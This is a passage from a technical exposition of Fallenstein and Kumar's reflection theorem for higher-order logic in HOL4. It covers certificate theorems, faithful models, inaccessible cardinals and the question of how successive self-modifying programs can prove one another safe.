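Ideally there would be one theorem to the effect that every term of outer HOL matches its quotation. HOL cannot state this, because quotation is not a function within HOL. Suc 0 and 1 are the same number, so any HOL function must treat them alike, but ⌜Suc 0⌝ and ⌜1⌝ are different trees. A function outside the logic has to do the quoting. HOL4 is a program in the language ML, and an ML function called term_to_deep reads the structure of an outer term and builds the inner one. Fallenstein and Kumar's program then proves a separate certificate theorem for each term. For Suc x, the conclusion of this theorem is:

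termsem s i v ⌜Suc x⌝ = to_inner Num (Suc x)

The left side of the equation is the meaning of the tree ⌜Suc x⌝. On the right side, Suc x is an actual number, and to_inner Num maps it to the set that stands for it. When x is 4, the equation is true if ⌜Suc x⌝ means the set that stands for 5.

Of course this depends on what s, i and v are. If i gave "Suc" the meaning of the doubling function, the left side would be the set for 8. The theorem therefore has assumptions, which fall into five kinds:

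1. *Background:* good_context mem s i. The relation mem obeys the axioms of set theory, and s and i meet some basic conditions, for example that equality has the right type.
2. *Faithful copies:* wf_to_inner (to_inner Num). The universe μ holds a faithful copy of the numbers. A term with more types needs one such assumption for each type variable and each type that is neither bool nor a function type.
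3. *Signature:* lookup s "Suc" = Some (Fun Num Num), and lookup s "num" = Some 0. Inner HOL has a constant "Suc" that takes numbers to numbers, and a type "num" that takes no arguments.
4. *Interpretation:* i "num" [] = range (to_inner Num), and i "Suc" [] = fun_to_inner (to_inner Num) (to_inner Num) Suc. In the model, "num" means the set of copied numbers and "Suc" means the copy of the real successor function. The empty brackets indicate that neither has type variables to fill in.
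5. *Valuation:* v ("x", Num) = to_inner Num x. The "x" on the left is a name in a tree, while the x on the right is a variable of outer HOL that stands for a number. The assumption links the two.

The program derives the theorem by working up from the leaves of the term, as termsem does. At each of the two leaves, the program adds the assumptions it needs. For the variable x, termsem returns v ("x", Num), and the valuation assumption equates this with to_inner Num x. For the constant Suc, termsem returns i "Suc" [], and the interpretation assumption equates this with the copy of Suc.

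Next comes the application of Suc to x. For this, the program uses a general theorem that Fallenstein and Kumar proved in advance:

if termsem s i v ftm = fun_to_inner ina inb f,
and termsem s i v xtm = ina x,
and ina and inb are well formed,
then termsem s i v (Comb ftm xtm) = inb (f x).

Here ftm and xtm are any two inner terms, and Comb ftm xtm is the application of ftm to xtm. The proof starts from the definition that the meaning of the application is the meaning of ftm applied to the meaning of xtm, which is the copy of f applied to ina x. The copy of f undoes ina, which gives back x because ina is a bijection, and then applies f and inb to give inb (f x). Taking Suc for f, and to_inner Num for both ina and inb, gives the certificate theorem for Suc x.

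The first two conditions of the rule have the same form as its conclusion, so the program can repeat it at every level. Suppose that the term is Even (Suc x), where Even is a predicate on numbers. The program adds a signature assumption and an interpretation assumption for "Even" and applies the rule again, now with bool_to_inner for inb:

termsem s i v ⌜Even (Suc x)⌝ = bool_to_inner (Even (Suc x))

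The quoted formula means True exactly when Suc x is even, by the definition of bool_to_inner. A reflection principle needs a certificate of this form to infer φ from the truth of ⌜φ⌝ in a model.

The meaning of the abstraction ⌜λx. Suc x⌝ is a function on all members of the set that "num" denotes, but the certificate for its body, Suc x, covers only sets of the form to_inner Num x. The program therefore also uses the interpretation assumption for "num", which makes the members exactly the sets of this form. For more complicated types, it needs a corresponding theorem about the meaning of the whole type, which it derives with a similar recursive algorithm on types. HOL treats "for all" and "there exists" as constants that apply to an abstraction, so the rules for constants, applications and abstractions suffice for them.

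A certificate theorem assumes that the model has the right meanings, but does not show that any such model exists. Fallenstein and Kumar discharge these assumptions by constructing a suitable interpretation and valuation from the definitions in the context.

### Certificates for programs

Fallenstein and Kumar note that their algorithm strongly resembles one by Myreen and Owens, two of Kumar's earlier co-authors. *Proof-producing translation of higher-order logic into pure and stateful ML* (Myreen and Owens, 2014) translates functions defined in HOL into CakeML, a subset of Standard ML. The usual method is to print the HOL definition in a programming language's syntax and hope that it behaves the same way, which Harrison once called "a glaring leap of faith". Myreen and Owens's translator instead proves a certificate theorem for each function.

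For the term n + 5, the certificate is that if the program variable n holds the integer n, then evaluating the program text "n+5" yields the integer n + 5. The translator also starts at the leaves, n and 5, and combines them with a lemma about addition. Its lemma for function application has the same structure as the one for inner HOL:

if evaluating the program text f yields a value that represents the function f,
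and evaluating the program text x yields a value that represents x,
then evaluating the text "f x" yields a value that represents f(x).

The difference arises because the meaning of a CakeML program is what happens when it runs, so a certificate also has to establish that the run ends without an error. For a recursive function, such as one that computes greatest common divisors, the translator needs an induction to show this. For 5 div n, it needs the condition that n is not 0. Terms of inner HOL never run, so a recursive function there is just a constant that denotes a set of pairs, and the interpretation assumption gives its meaning in one step.

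A second difference, which follows from this, is that Fallenstein and Kumar can state their certificates as equations, while Myreen and Owens work with a relation between HOL objects and program values. A function in set theory is determined by its input-output pairs, but many programs can represent the same function. For example, "n+5" and "5+n" are different code with the same results. Fallenstein and Kumar also have to handle more terms. Myreen and Owens cover the part of HOL that resembles a functional programming language, but a safety condition may well begin with "for every time t", which no program can check by trying all the values of t.

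The two kinds of certificate address different parts of the engineer's problem. Kumar and colleagues obtained their verified kernel by applying Myreen and Owens's translator to a version of the HOL Light kernel they had written in HOL. Ho, Abrahamsson and colleagues later extended the translation to programs with input and output. The project eventually produced a complete theorem prover, a clone of HOL Light that Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) present in *Candle*. They prove, down to the machine code, that every theorem it exports is valid in higher-order logic. An engineer who used such a checker would no longer have to worry about bugs in its code, but would still need a certificate theorem for the safety condition and a model that satisfies its assumptions.

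## How is a model built in which defined constants keep their meaning?

The certificate theorem for Suc x assumes that the model gives "num" and "Suc" their outer meanings. To remove such assumptions, Fallenstein and Kumar's program needs a particular signature, interpretation and valuation for which it can prove that they hold. Kumar and colleagues had already shown that HOL with definitions has models, given an infinite set, but those models may give a constant a different meaning than outer HOL does. The program therefore goes through the outer definitions one at a time and corrects the interpretation after each.

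### Contexts and updates

A theorem prover accumulates definitions as people use it. The context records this history as a list of updates, of which Kumar and colleagues define five kinds:

| Update | What it adds | What it requires, besides well-formed input | How to extend a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New type | a type name with a number of arguments | an unused name | let the type stand for the set of truth values |
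| New constant | a constant with a type | an unused name | pick any element of the type |
| Defined type | a type, two conversion functions and two axioms | unused names and an inner proof that the type is not empty | use a subset of an existing type |
| Defined constants | one or more constants and one axiom | unused names and an inner proof of the axiom from witnesses | use the meanings of the witnesses |
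| New axiom | any formula | nothing more | no general method |

A defined type is a copy of part of an existing type. Suppose that a user wants a type "minute" for the numbers below 60. The update adds a function rep, which takes each minute to its number, and a function abs, which goes the other way. It has these axioms:

abs (rep a) = a
r < 60 ⟺ rep (abs r) = r

Together they make the minutes correspond one-to-one to the numbers below 60. Since HOL has no empty types, the user first has to prove that there is a number below 60.

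A user can define a constant by a property instead of an equation, for example by introducing a constant "limit" with the single axiom limit > 0. The definition rule requires a witness, say 1, and a proof that limit > 0 follows from limit = 1. The witness doesn't become part of the theory, and nobody can prove either limit = 1 or limit ≠ 1. An ordinary definition such as double = λn. n + n is the special case in which the axiom is the equation itself.

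Kumar and colleagues call an update sound if every model of the old theory extends to a model of the new one, with all the old types and constants unchanged. They proved that every kind of update except adding an axiom is sound. The proof for defined types took about 400 lines of script, mostly because the rule introduces so many things at once, and the proof for defined constants took about 200.

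No such theorem can cover new axioms, because a user can assert "false" as an axiom, and then there is no model. HOL Light's standard library uses the rule for adding axioms three times, for extensionality, choice and infinity, and Kumar and colleagues handled each separately. Fallenstein and Kumar's program doesn't support any other new axioms. Any extra assumption used in the proofs about candidate systems has to appear as a hypothesis in the sentence itself, like H(t) in model polymorphism.

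### Correcting the model after each update

One can build a model of a whole context by starting at the bottom and extending the model once for each update. In that model, "limit" means 1, because the witness was 1. In outer HOL, limit is some positive number that nobody can determine, so "limit = 1" is true in the model but cannot be proved in outer HOL.

The types don't match either. The soundness proof for defined types interprets a defined type as a subset of the old type, so the minute 5 and the number 5 are the same set. But to_inner maps the minutes to sets with a different tag from the numbers.

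The program therefore imposes a constraint on everything that an update introduces. For limit, the constraint is:

i "limit" [] = to_inner Num limit

The limit on the right is the outer constant, so the equation makes sense even though nobody knows the constant's value. For the other update, "minute" must mean range (to_inner Minute), and "abs" and "rep" the copies of the outer functions.

Changing an interpretation can stop it from being a model, so the program has to prove that the update's axioms are still true. For limit > 0, the proof goes like this:

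1. In outer HOL, limit > 0 is a theorem, because the outer definition of limit has the same axiom.
2. The program runs the certificate algorithm on this axiom and gets termsem s i v ⌜limit > 0⌝ = bool_to_inner (limit > 0).
3. The certificate's assumption about "limit" is true because of the new constraint. Its assumptions about the older names, such as "num", are true because of the constraints on earlier updates.
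4. By line 1, the right side of the equation is True, so the axiom is true in the model.

So the program uses the certificate algorithm on the definitions as well as on the sentence the user cares about. The inner context also has to replay the outer one faithfully. For example, if the inner definition had the axiom limit > 5, line 1 of the proof would require an outer proof of limit > 5, and there isn't one.

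The axioms of earlier updates remain true because they don't contain the new names, and the meaning of a term depends only on the names in it. For a constant like "double", the constraint changes nothing, because if "+" already matches its outer counterpart, the equation leaves only one possible meaning for "double". The corrections matter for types and for constants that their axioms don't fully determine.

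Defined types also require a proof that to_inner is well formed, meaning that it pairs the elements of the type one-to-one with the members of some set in μ. Suppose this is known for num, and let x be the set whose members to_inner Num pairs with the numbers. The axioms of set theory provide the subset of x that contains only the members paired with numbers below 60. Mapping each minute to the member paired with its number then pairs the minutes one-to-one with the members of this subset, so a well-formed map exists for Hilbert choice to pick.

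The same argument works for every defined type, because each is a copy of part of an older type. The type num, for example, is defined from ind, the built-in type of individuals. The program follows the definitions back and removes every well-formedness assumption except those for ind and for type variables in the user's sentence.

### One constant at many types

Type variables make the constraints much harder to state. Suppose a context introduces a constant "head", of type α list → α, whose only axiom is that the head of a list beginning with x is x. The axiom doesn't cover the empty list, [], so head [] is some undetermined number for lists of numbers and some undetermined truth value for lists of truth values.

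Suppose a sentence uses head at both types. Inner HOL has one constant named "head", whose meaning depends on the set that stands for α. An interpretation has to supply a function i "head" [X] for every non-empty set X in μ. HOL formulas cannot quantify over types, so they cannot express the ideal constraint, which is that for every outer type, if X is the set of copies of the type's objects, then i "head" [X] is the copy of head at that type. Most of the sets in μ aren't the chosen copy of any outer type, and "head" needs a meaning for them too.

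Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by constraining only the instances that they need. A sentence is finite, so it uses each constant at finitely many types. In this example there are two constraints on "head":

i "head" [range (to_inner Num)] = fun_to_inner (to_inner (List Num)) (to_inner Num) head
i "head" [Boolset] = fun_to_inner (to_inner (List Bool)) bool_to_inner head

Boolset is the set of the two truth values. The outer constant head on the right is the version for lists of numbers in one equation and for lists of truth values in the other. For any other set X, the program leaves i "head" [X] as the soundness theorem supplied it. The type operator "list" needs the same kind of constraints, so that lists over the copied numbers are the copies of lists of numbers.

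The interpretation remains a model only if it satisfies the axiom about head for every X. For the copied numbers and the truth values, the program produces a certificate for the axiom at each of these types, as it did for limit > 0. For all other sets, the axiom was true before the change and still is. The certificates may mention other constants at particular types, such as the function that puts a number at the front of a list, and those instances must match too.

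The second half of this argument is missing for a new axiom. If an axiom with type variables were true in outer HOL, certificates could show that it is true in the model at the constrained instances. But the axiom has to hold whichever non-empty sets interpret its type variables, and without a soundness theorem for the update, nothing guarantees that it holds at the other instances.

The tags that to_inner attaches keep these constraints separate. If numbers and times shared a set of copies, the constraints on "head" for both types would apply to the same X and could contradict each other at the empty list.

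MIRI remarked, without giving details, that the most important unforeseen difficulty arose from HOL's polymorphism, and this is very probably what it meant. The earlier work on self-trusting agents used arithmetic and set theory, which have no type variables. A constant there has one meaning in a model, so one can simply require that meaning to be the right one. In HOL, the program constructs a model for each input, with the constraints that input requires, rather than a single reflective model that works for every sentence.

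### Where the replay starts

Every user of HOL shares a base context that lies beneath all the definitions. It contains truth values, functions, equality, the logical connectives, Hilbert choice, the type ind and the three standard axioms. Kumar and colleagues proved that this context has a model if μ obeys the axioms of set theory, including infinity. The connectives need no correction, because any model that satisfies their definitions gives them their usual meanings, so only ind and Hilbert choice remain to be dealt with.

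The axiom of infinity requires a function on the individuals that is one-to-one but doesn't reach all of them, so in the original model ind can stand for any infinite set. Fallenstein and Kumar replace this set with range (to_inner Ind), the set of copies of the outer individuals. If to_inner is well formed at ind, the new set is also infinite, because outer HOL has infinitely many individuals. The same assumption makes the type match. HOL can't prove this assumption, because μ is a variable and might be too small.

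Hilbert choice is more awkward because it has no definition to replay, only an axiom that doesn't fully determine its values. For instance, εn. n > 5 is a number above 5, but HOL doesn't determine which one. The inner operator has to return the same value as the outer one, or a sentence about that number could be true in the model and false outside it.

Constraints fix this at any particular type. At num, for example, the inner operator has to take the copy of each property P of numbers to the copy of ε P. This satisfies the axiom because if some number has the property P, then ε P has it by the outer axiom, and so the copy of ε P has the copied property. The argument covers every property in the model, because a function type in HOL stands for the set of all functions, and each function from the copied numbers to the truth values is the copy of an outer property.

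The choice operator has a type variable, so again the program can constrain it only at finitely many types. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the earlier proof to show that the base context has a model for any finite number of such constraints. The constraints may concern types, such as num, that the context defines only later. This is not circular, because an interpretation takes sets as arguments, and the set of copied numbers exists in μ even before the inner theory has a name for it.

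### Variables, and what the user supplies

The valuation is easier to build. The program starts with an arbitrary one and changes it at the input's free variables. For example, if x is a free variable of type num, the name "x" gets the value to_inner Num x. If the input has no free variables or type variables, the valuation needs no changes.

The user has to supply the context. HOL4 tracks definitions as it runs but typically doesn't represent their history explicitly in its theorems. The program needs this history as an explicit list in inner HOL, and Fallenstein and Kumar provide tools to help build it. The translation isn't always direct because, for example, HOL4 lets users redefine a name, whereas the contexts of Kumar and colleagues are linear and never reuse a name. A valid context also requires inner proofs for its definitions, such as the proof that there is a number below 60. The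 signature can then be calculated from the context.

The automation is around 1,800 lines of ML, supported by around 1,000 lines of proof script about constrained interpretations. The proof script proves the general facts once, and the ML code applies them to each new sentence and context. The published code, *hol-reflection*, builds on a copy of the CakeML project's repository.

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the result with a two-place predicate Safe, which can be any such predicate on numbers. As a simple example, they let Safe t v mean that v is not the successor of t. For the sentence "∀t. Safe t 0", the program produces this certificate:

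is_set_theory mem ∧ wf_to_inner (to_inner Ind) ⇒
termsem (sigof inner_ctxt) constrained_model constrained_valuation ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝ = bool_to_inner (∀t. Safe t 0)

Here inner_ctxt is the replayed context, and sigof extracts its signature. Particular objects have replaced the free variables s, i and v, and all the assumptions about "Safe", "num" and the other names are gone. Two assumptions about μ remain: its membership relation obeys the axioms of set theory, and μ holds a faithful copy of the individuals.

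## What must be assumed for provability to imply truth?

HOL cannot prove that any type μ of sets satisfies both assumptions that remain in the certificate theorem for "∀t. Safe t 0". Fallenstein and Kumar replace these assumptions with two statements about the size of μ, then combine the certificate with the soundness theorem to get reflection.

### The axioms

Kumar and colleagues took their axioms from Zermelo's original system of set theory. They wrote is_set_theory mem for the conjunction of five of them:

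| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | x = y ⟺ ∀a. (mem a x ⟺ mem a y) | sets with the same members are equal |
| Separation | mem a (sub x P) ⟺ mem a x ∧ P a | any property P carves a subset out of x |
| Power set | mem a (power x) ⟺ ∀b. (mem b a ⇒ mem b x) | the subsets of x form a set |
| Union | mem a (union x) ⟺ ∃b. mem a b ∧ mem b x | the members of the members of x form a set |
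| Pairing | mem a (upair x y) ⟺ a = x ∨ a = y | any two sets are the members of a third |

These are enough to build everything used in the semantics of HOL. Separation gives the empty set, and pairing then gives a set with exactly two members, which serves as the set of truth values. An ordered pair (a, b) is the set {{a}, {a, b}}. If a is in x and b is in y, this pair is a subset of the power set of x ∪ y, so taking the power set of x ∪ y twice and then applying separation gives the set of all such pairs. A function from x to y is a set of these pairs, so one more power set and one more separation give the set of all such functions.

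The sixth axiom asserts that some set has infinitely many members:

∃inf. is_infinite mem inf

Kumar and colleagues keep the sixth axiom, infinity, separate so that they can prove as much as possible without it. The first five axioms are enough to prove that the inference rules are sound and that HOL without its own axiom of infinity has a model. The natural numbers satisfy those five axioms when membership is defined by binary digits, so the consistency of this smaller logic can be proved in HOL without further assumptions. The sixth axiom is needed only for ind, the type of individuals. Fallenstein and Kumar's certificate doesn't list it separately, because a faithful copy of the individuals is already an infinite set.

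The list omits the axioms of replacement and choice. The semantics of HOL does not use replacement, by which the image of a set under any function is a set. Choice follows from the other axioms and the choice operator of outer HOL. Given a set of non-empty sets, the operator picks a member of each, and these choices form a set-theoretic function by separation.

The separation axiom is stronger than the textbook version. Its P can be any predicate of outer HOL, whereas first-order set theory allows only properties that a formula of set theory can express. Kumar and colleagues adopted the stronger form for convenience, and their proofs don't use the extra cases.

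### Sizes that are hard to reach

If a mistake in the definition of is_set_theory made it impossible to satisfy together with infinity, every theorem that assumed both would be vacuously true. Kumar and colleagues could test the first five axioms on the natural numbers, but no such test within HOL can include the sixth, infinity. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wanted to derive all six from an assumption that set theorists had long studied. They assume that the cardinality of μ is strongly inaccessible.

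To compare sizes, let s ≺ t mean that there is a one-to-one function from s to t but none from t to s. In HOL4, the definition of a strongly inaccessible size has three parts:

strongly_inaccessible X ⟺ regular_cardinal X ∧ strong_limit_cardinal X ∧ ¬countable X

A collection is *countable* if there is a one-to-one function from it to the natural numbers. The natural numbers fail the definition only because they are countable. Unger (2011), in *Introduction to Large Cardinals*, models the other two conditions on them, since a finite set has only finitely many subsets and the union of finitely many finite sets is finite.

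A size is a *strong limit* if every smaller set also has a smaller power set. With P(x) for the collection of all subsets of x, the formula is:

strong_limit_cardinal X ⟺ ∀x. x ⊆ X ∧ x ≺ X ⇒ P(x) ≺ X

The smallest uncountable size, ℵ₁, fails this test. The set of natural numbers is smaller than ℵ₁, but by Cantor's theorem it has uncountably many subsets, which is at least ℵ₁ of them. (ℵ₁ does pass the next test, because countably many countable sets have a countable union.)

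A size is *regular* if one cannot reach it by joining together a smaller number of smaller sets:

regular_cardinal X ⟺
for every J ⊆ X with J ≺ X and every function f:
if f j ⊆ X and f j ≺ X for all j ∈ J, then ⋃{f j | j ∈ J} ≺ X

Here J is a set of labels, f j is the set with label j, and ⋃{f j | j ∈ J} is the union of these sets. For an example that is not regular, let B be the union of the set of natural numbers, its power set, the power set of that, and so on. Each set in this sequence is smaller than B, and there are only countably many, so B is not regular. But B is uncountable, and it is a strong limit because anything smaller than B is no larger than some set in the sequence, so its power set is no larger than the next one.

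Only a size far beyond B can pass all three tests. Unger explains why one might believe that such a size exists. The ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, are too numerous to form a set. If one pretends that they do form a set, its size is uncountable, regular and a strong limit. Assuming an inaccessible cardinal means assuming that some actual set has a size with these properties. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because such a cardinal gives rise to a model of ZFC, and ZFC would then prove its own consistency.

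### From a size to a membership relation

Fallenstein and Kumar's reduction theorem states that a type of this size has a suitable membership relation:

if strongly_inaccessible U(:μ), then some relation mem on μ has these properties:

- is_set_theory mem
- for every s ≺ U(:μ), there is an x with {a | mem a x} = s
- is_infinite mem y for at least one y

By the middle clause, if a collection s of elements of μ is smaller than μ, then some set x in μ has exactly the elements of s as its members.

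The main lemma in the proof, shown by a standard counting argument, is that μ has exactly as many elements as it has subsets smaller than itself. The elements of μ can be well-ordered so that each has fewer than μ predecessors. If a smaller subset had elements arbitrarily far up, μ would be the union of fewer than μ sets, each smaller than μ, contradicting regularity. So every smaller subset lies below some element. Since μ is a strong limit, the set of elements below any one element has fewer than μ subsets. There are μ elements, so there are at most μ smaller subsets. There are also at least μ, because each element forms a subset on its own.

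The lemma provides a one-to-one pairing g that assigns to each element x of μ a smaller subset g x, and that leaves out no smaller subset. Now let mem a x mean that a belongs to g x. The axioms follow quickly:

- Extensionality holds because g never assigns the same subset twice.
- Separation holds because a part of a smaller subset is itself a smaller subset.
- Pairing holds because a subset with at most two elements is smaller than μ.
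- Union holds because μ is regular.
- Power set holds because μ is a strong limit.
- Infinity holds because μ is uncountable, so a countably infinite subset is smaller than μ.

The same construction produces the universe of numbers with binary digits. The smaller subsets of the natural numbers are the finite ones, and g assigns the subset {0, 2} to the number 5. The natural numbers satisfy every condition except uncountability, so they fail only the axiom of infinity.

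### More than HOL needs

HOL has much smaller models. One can build the universe of sets in stages, starting from nothing and forming at each stage all the sets whose members are already there. The finite stages contain only finite sets. The set of natural numbers appears right after them, then its power set, and so on through a second infinite run of stages up to stage ω + ω. According to Pitts, the non-empty sets formed before stage ω + ω are enough to interpret HOL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* describes all the sets before that stage as the standard model of Zermelo's theory with choice. ZFC adds the axiom of replacement, which HOL does not use, and a standard model of ZFC consists of the sets formed before stage κ for some strongly inaccessible κ.

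B has exactly as many elements as there are sets before stage ω + ω, so a type of that size would do for μ, even though B is not regular. Nothing smaller would do, because the universe has to contain an infinite set, its power set, the power set of that, and so on. ZFC proves that B exists, so a mathematician who accepts ZFC can conclude that HOL has a model without assuming any large cardinals.

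Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that their assumption is strictly stronger than a model of HOL requires. They wanted to build confidence in the definition of is_set_theory, and an implication from a well-known assumption is enough for that. They left finding a large-cardinal assumption equivalent to the six axioms to future work. The extra strength gives them the middle clause of the reduction theorem, which fails for the sets before stage ω + ω. The natural numbers, their power set, the power set of that and so on form a countable collection, but its elements appear at later and later stages, so no set formed before stage ω + ω contains them all.

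Harrison had come closer to the minimum assumption in 2006. In his version with a new axiom, the universe must contain an infinite set and be closed under power sets in the sense of a strong limit, but it need not be regular. The drawback, according to Kumar and colleagues, is that the sets in this construction come in levels, each with its own empty set, so it violates extensionality and does not satisfy is_set_theory. They also found an explicit membership relation easier to work with than an assumption about size alone.

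The question of the minimum assumptions came up again in *HOL in HOL* (2026), which proves in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL that HOL with infinity is consistent. The proof requires a universe of sets with a small list of properties. The only such universe the paper provides is Lawrence Paulson's, which satisfies all of ZFC. The paper does not show that a weaker one exists, such as a single strong-limit type above ind.

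One inaccessible cardinal is still a moderate assumption compared with those of other proof assistants. *Wetzel* (2022), a paper about a computer-checked result related to the continuum hypothesis, discusses an earlier system that adds set theory to HOL. That system is at least as strong as ZF and no stronger than ZF with one inaccessible cardinal. The logics of the widely used provers Coq and Lean are stronger than set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals.

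### Deriving the reflection theorem

In the example predicate, Safe t v means v ≠ Suc t. The sentence "∀t. Safe t 0" therefore means that 0 is not the successor of any number, which is true. The statement that inner HOL proves it is

(thyof inner_ctxt, []) |- ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝

where thyof turns the replayed context into a theory and the empty brackets indicate that the proof uses no further hypotheses. To get from there to the sentence itself, suppose first that mem obeys the axioms and that μ holds a faithful copy of the individuals. Then:

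1. Assume that inner HOL proves ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝.
2. By the soundness theorem, ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝ means True in every model of the theory, under every valuation.
3. The reflective model that the program has built is one of these models, so ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝ means True there.
4. By the certificate theorem, its meaning there is bool_to_inner (∀t. Safe t 0), so this is True as well.
5. The function bool_to_inner returns True only for true statements. Hence ∀t. Safe t 0.

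This gives a first version of the reflection theorem:

is_set_theory mem ∧ wf_to_inner (to_inner Ind) ⇒
(thyof inner_ctxt, []) |- ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝ ⇒ ∀t. Safe t 0

The relation mem now occurs only in the assumptions. Provability concerns trees and rules, and the sentence concerns numbers, so neither depends on which membership relation the proof used. If μ is strongly inaccessible, the reduction theorem gives a relation that satisfies the axioms, and the program can replace the first assumption with the one about size.

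For the second assumption, suppose that ind is smaller than μ. Then there is a one-to-one function from the individuals to elements of μ, and the collection of its values is also smaller than μ. By the middle clause of the reduction theorem, some set in μ has exactly these values as its members. The function is therefore a well-formed map, so Hilbert choice has one to pick when it defines to_inner at ind. The final theorem is:

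strongly_inaccessible U(:μ) ∧ U(:ind) ≺ U(:μ) ⇒
(thyof inner_ctxt, []) |- ⌜∀t. Safe t 0⌝ ⇒ ∀t. Safe t 0

### Reflection for a false sentence

Replace 0 by 1. The sentence "∀t. Safe t 1" means that 1 is not the successor of any number, which is false, since 1 is the successor of 0. Fallenstein and Kumar's program nevertheless proves the corresponding theorem:

strongly_inaccessible U(:μ) ∧ U(:ind) ≺ U(:μ) ⇒
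(thyof inner_ctxt, []) |- ⌜∀t. Safe t 1⌝ ⇒ ∀t. Safe t 1

None of the five steps depended on whether the sentence was true. The certificate theorem equates the meaning of the quoted sentence with the copy of its truth value, and here both are False.

There is no contradiction, because an implication with a false conclusion is true when its premise is also false. Under the assumptions about size, the theorem means that inner HOL does not prove ⌜∀t. Safe t 1⌝. A contradiction would also require an inner proof of that sentence. Such a proof would refute the assumptions about μ, but not the theorem.

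The reflection theorem needs an assumption such as the large cardinal when v = 1, but not when v = 0. For v = 0, outer HOL can prove "∀t. Safe t 0" directly, so the reflection theorem follows without any assumption about μ. For v = 1, inner HOL can prove the negation of ⌜∀t. Safe t 1⌝ by calculating that 1 = Suc 0. If it also proved ⌜∀t. Safe t 1⌝, it would be inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything. Inner HOL therefore fails to prove this sentence exactly when it is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem, proving its consistency requires an extra assumption. The engineer with the operating system doesn't know in advance which case a future candidate will fall under, and so needs a theorem that covers both.

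### One theorem for every number

Running the program separately on 0, 1, 2, … would produce a separate theorem for each number, and no finite proof could combine them all into a statement about every number. Quoting the sentence with a variable in it doesn't help. In ⌜∀t. Safe t v⌝, the "v" is a variable of inner HOL, and a HOL theorem with a free variable holds for every value of that variable. An inner proof of this sentence would therefore have to show that no number is a successor, so no such proof exists if inner HOL is consistent. The theorem "if ⌜∀t. Safe t v⌝ is provable, then ∀t. Safe t v" is correct but useless to somebody who has an inner proof only for v = 0.

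Uniform reflection requires an inner proof about only the value in question. Fallenstein and Kumar define a function in outer HOL,

quote : num → term

which takes a number and returns the inner term that denotes it. For example, quote 2 is the tree ⌜Suc (Suc 0)⌝. One can define such a function by recursion:

quote 0 = ⌜0⌝
quote (Suc n) = Comb ⌜Suc⌝ (quote n)

Quotation in general cannot be a function within HOL, but quote can, because its input is a number rather than an expression for one. Both quote (Suc 0) and quote 1 therefore return the tree ⌜Suc 0⌝.

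The program builds the quoted sentence as before, but inserts quote v wherever the variable v would have gone. It then needs one more fact for the certificate, namely that the inner term quote v means to_inner Num v in the reflective model. This follows by induction on v. For 0, it is the constraint on the constant "0". If it holds for n, then the rule for applications and the constraint on "Suc" give it for Suc n. The rest of the derivation goes through unchanged, and the result is:

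strongly_inaccessible U(:μ) ∧ U(:ind) ≺ U(:μ) ⇒
∀v. (thyof inner_ctxt, []) |- ⌜∀t. Safe t v⌝ ⇒ ∀t. Safe t v

In this formula, the v inside the quotation marks stands for quote v. The quantifier "∀v" belongs to outer HOL, so its scope includes both the numeral in the quoted sentence and the number in the conclusion. For v = 0, the premise and the conclusion are both true. Every positive v is the successor of some number, so the conclusion is false. The theorem therefore implies that inner HOL has no proof of the sentence for any positive v.

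The engineer needs a theorem of this kind. If numbers encode the candidate programs and Safe expresses the safety requirement, the theorem covers every candidate that comes with a valid proof, and the engineer can prove the theorem before any candidate exists.

### What the sentence may contain

The sentence φ may contain type variables, but each one adds an assumption. Suppose that φ is "reversing a list twice gives the original list", for lists of type α list. The certificate then also assumes that μ holds a faithful copy of α, which the program can replace with:

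U(:α) ≺ U(:μ)

The resulting theorem applies to every type α that is smaller than μ. Types without variables need no added assumption about their size, because the assumption about ind covers them. For instance, the type of functions from numbers to truth values has one element for each set of numbers. It may be larger than ind, but it is still smaller than μ because μ is a strong limit. Every other type built from ind and bool is smaller than μ for the same reason.

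The type μ must not occur in φ. If it did, the program would treat μ like any other type variable and add the assumption U(:μ) ≺ U(:μ), which is never true, so the theorem would hold but could never be applied. This restriction excludes sentences such as "strongly_inaccessible U(:μ) ⇒ ψ", which might otherwise let the inner proofs use the large cardinal too. A successor therefore cannot use the theorem as it stands to justify a successor of its own.

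## How can the principle be used again by each successor?

Given one strongly inaccessible cardinal, the uniform reflection theorem covers every update that comes with a valid proof in inner HOL. The theorem is not enough if an update v has its own replacement mechanism. Proving v safe then requires proving that every program v might install later is safe. The proof for v therefore has to contain an argument like the engineer's, that any program w that v accepts is safe because v accepts w only with a proof of its safety.

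Inner HOL is the same logic as outer HOL, so it can prove a reflection theorem too, about yet another copy of HOL defined within it:

strongly_inaccessible U(:μ) ∧ U(:ind) ≺ U(:μ) ⇒
if ⌜w is safe⌝ is provable, then w is safe

The proof for v needs the second line on its own. HOL doesn't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, so the proof's writer cannot remove the first line. An update without a replacement mechanism can still pass, but the argument for an update that accepts arbitrary new versions cannot be completed. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore want a principle that can be applied repeatedly, so proofs in inner HOL must be able to assume large cardinals too.

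### Putting the assumption into the sentence

Successors cannot simply prove the conditional sentence strongly_inaccessible U(:μ) ⇒ ψ, where ψ is the safety claim. This sentence mentions μ, which leads to the impossible assumption U(:μ) ≺ U(:μ).

A better program could not remove the need for a further assumption. Let HOL₁ be HOL plus the assumption that μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than ind. An inner proof of "if μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than ind, then false" would show that HOL₁ is inconsistent. If reflection worked for this sentence with no further assumption, HOL₁ could prove that no such proof exists, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL₁ would then be inconsistent.

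One can instead use a different type variable, ν, and have successors prove strongly_inaccessible U(:ν) ⇒ ψ. Apart from the usual assumption about ind, the program's theorem then assumes

strongly_inaccessible U(:μ) ∧ strongly_inaccessible U(:ν) ∧ U(:ν) ≺ U(:μ)

and concludes that if the conditional sentence is provable, then ψ. These assumptions can all be true together. The inner proof may now use one inaccessible cardinal, but the outer theorem needs two, one larger than the other. If inner proofs are to use two, the outer theorem needs three, and so on.

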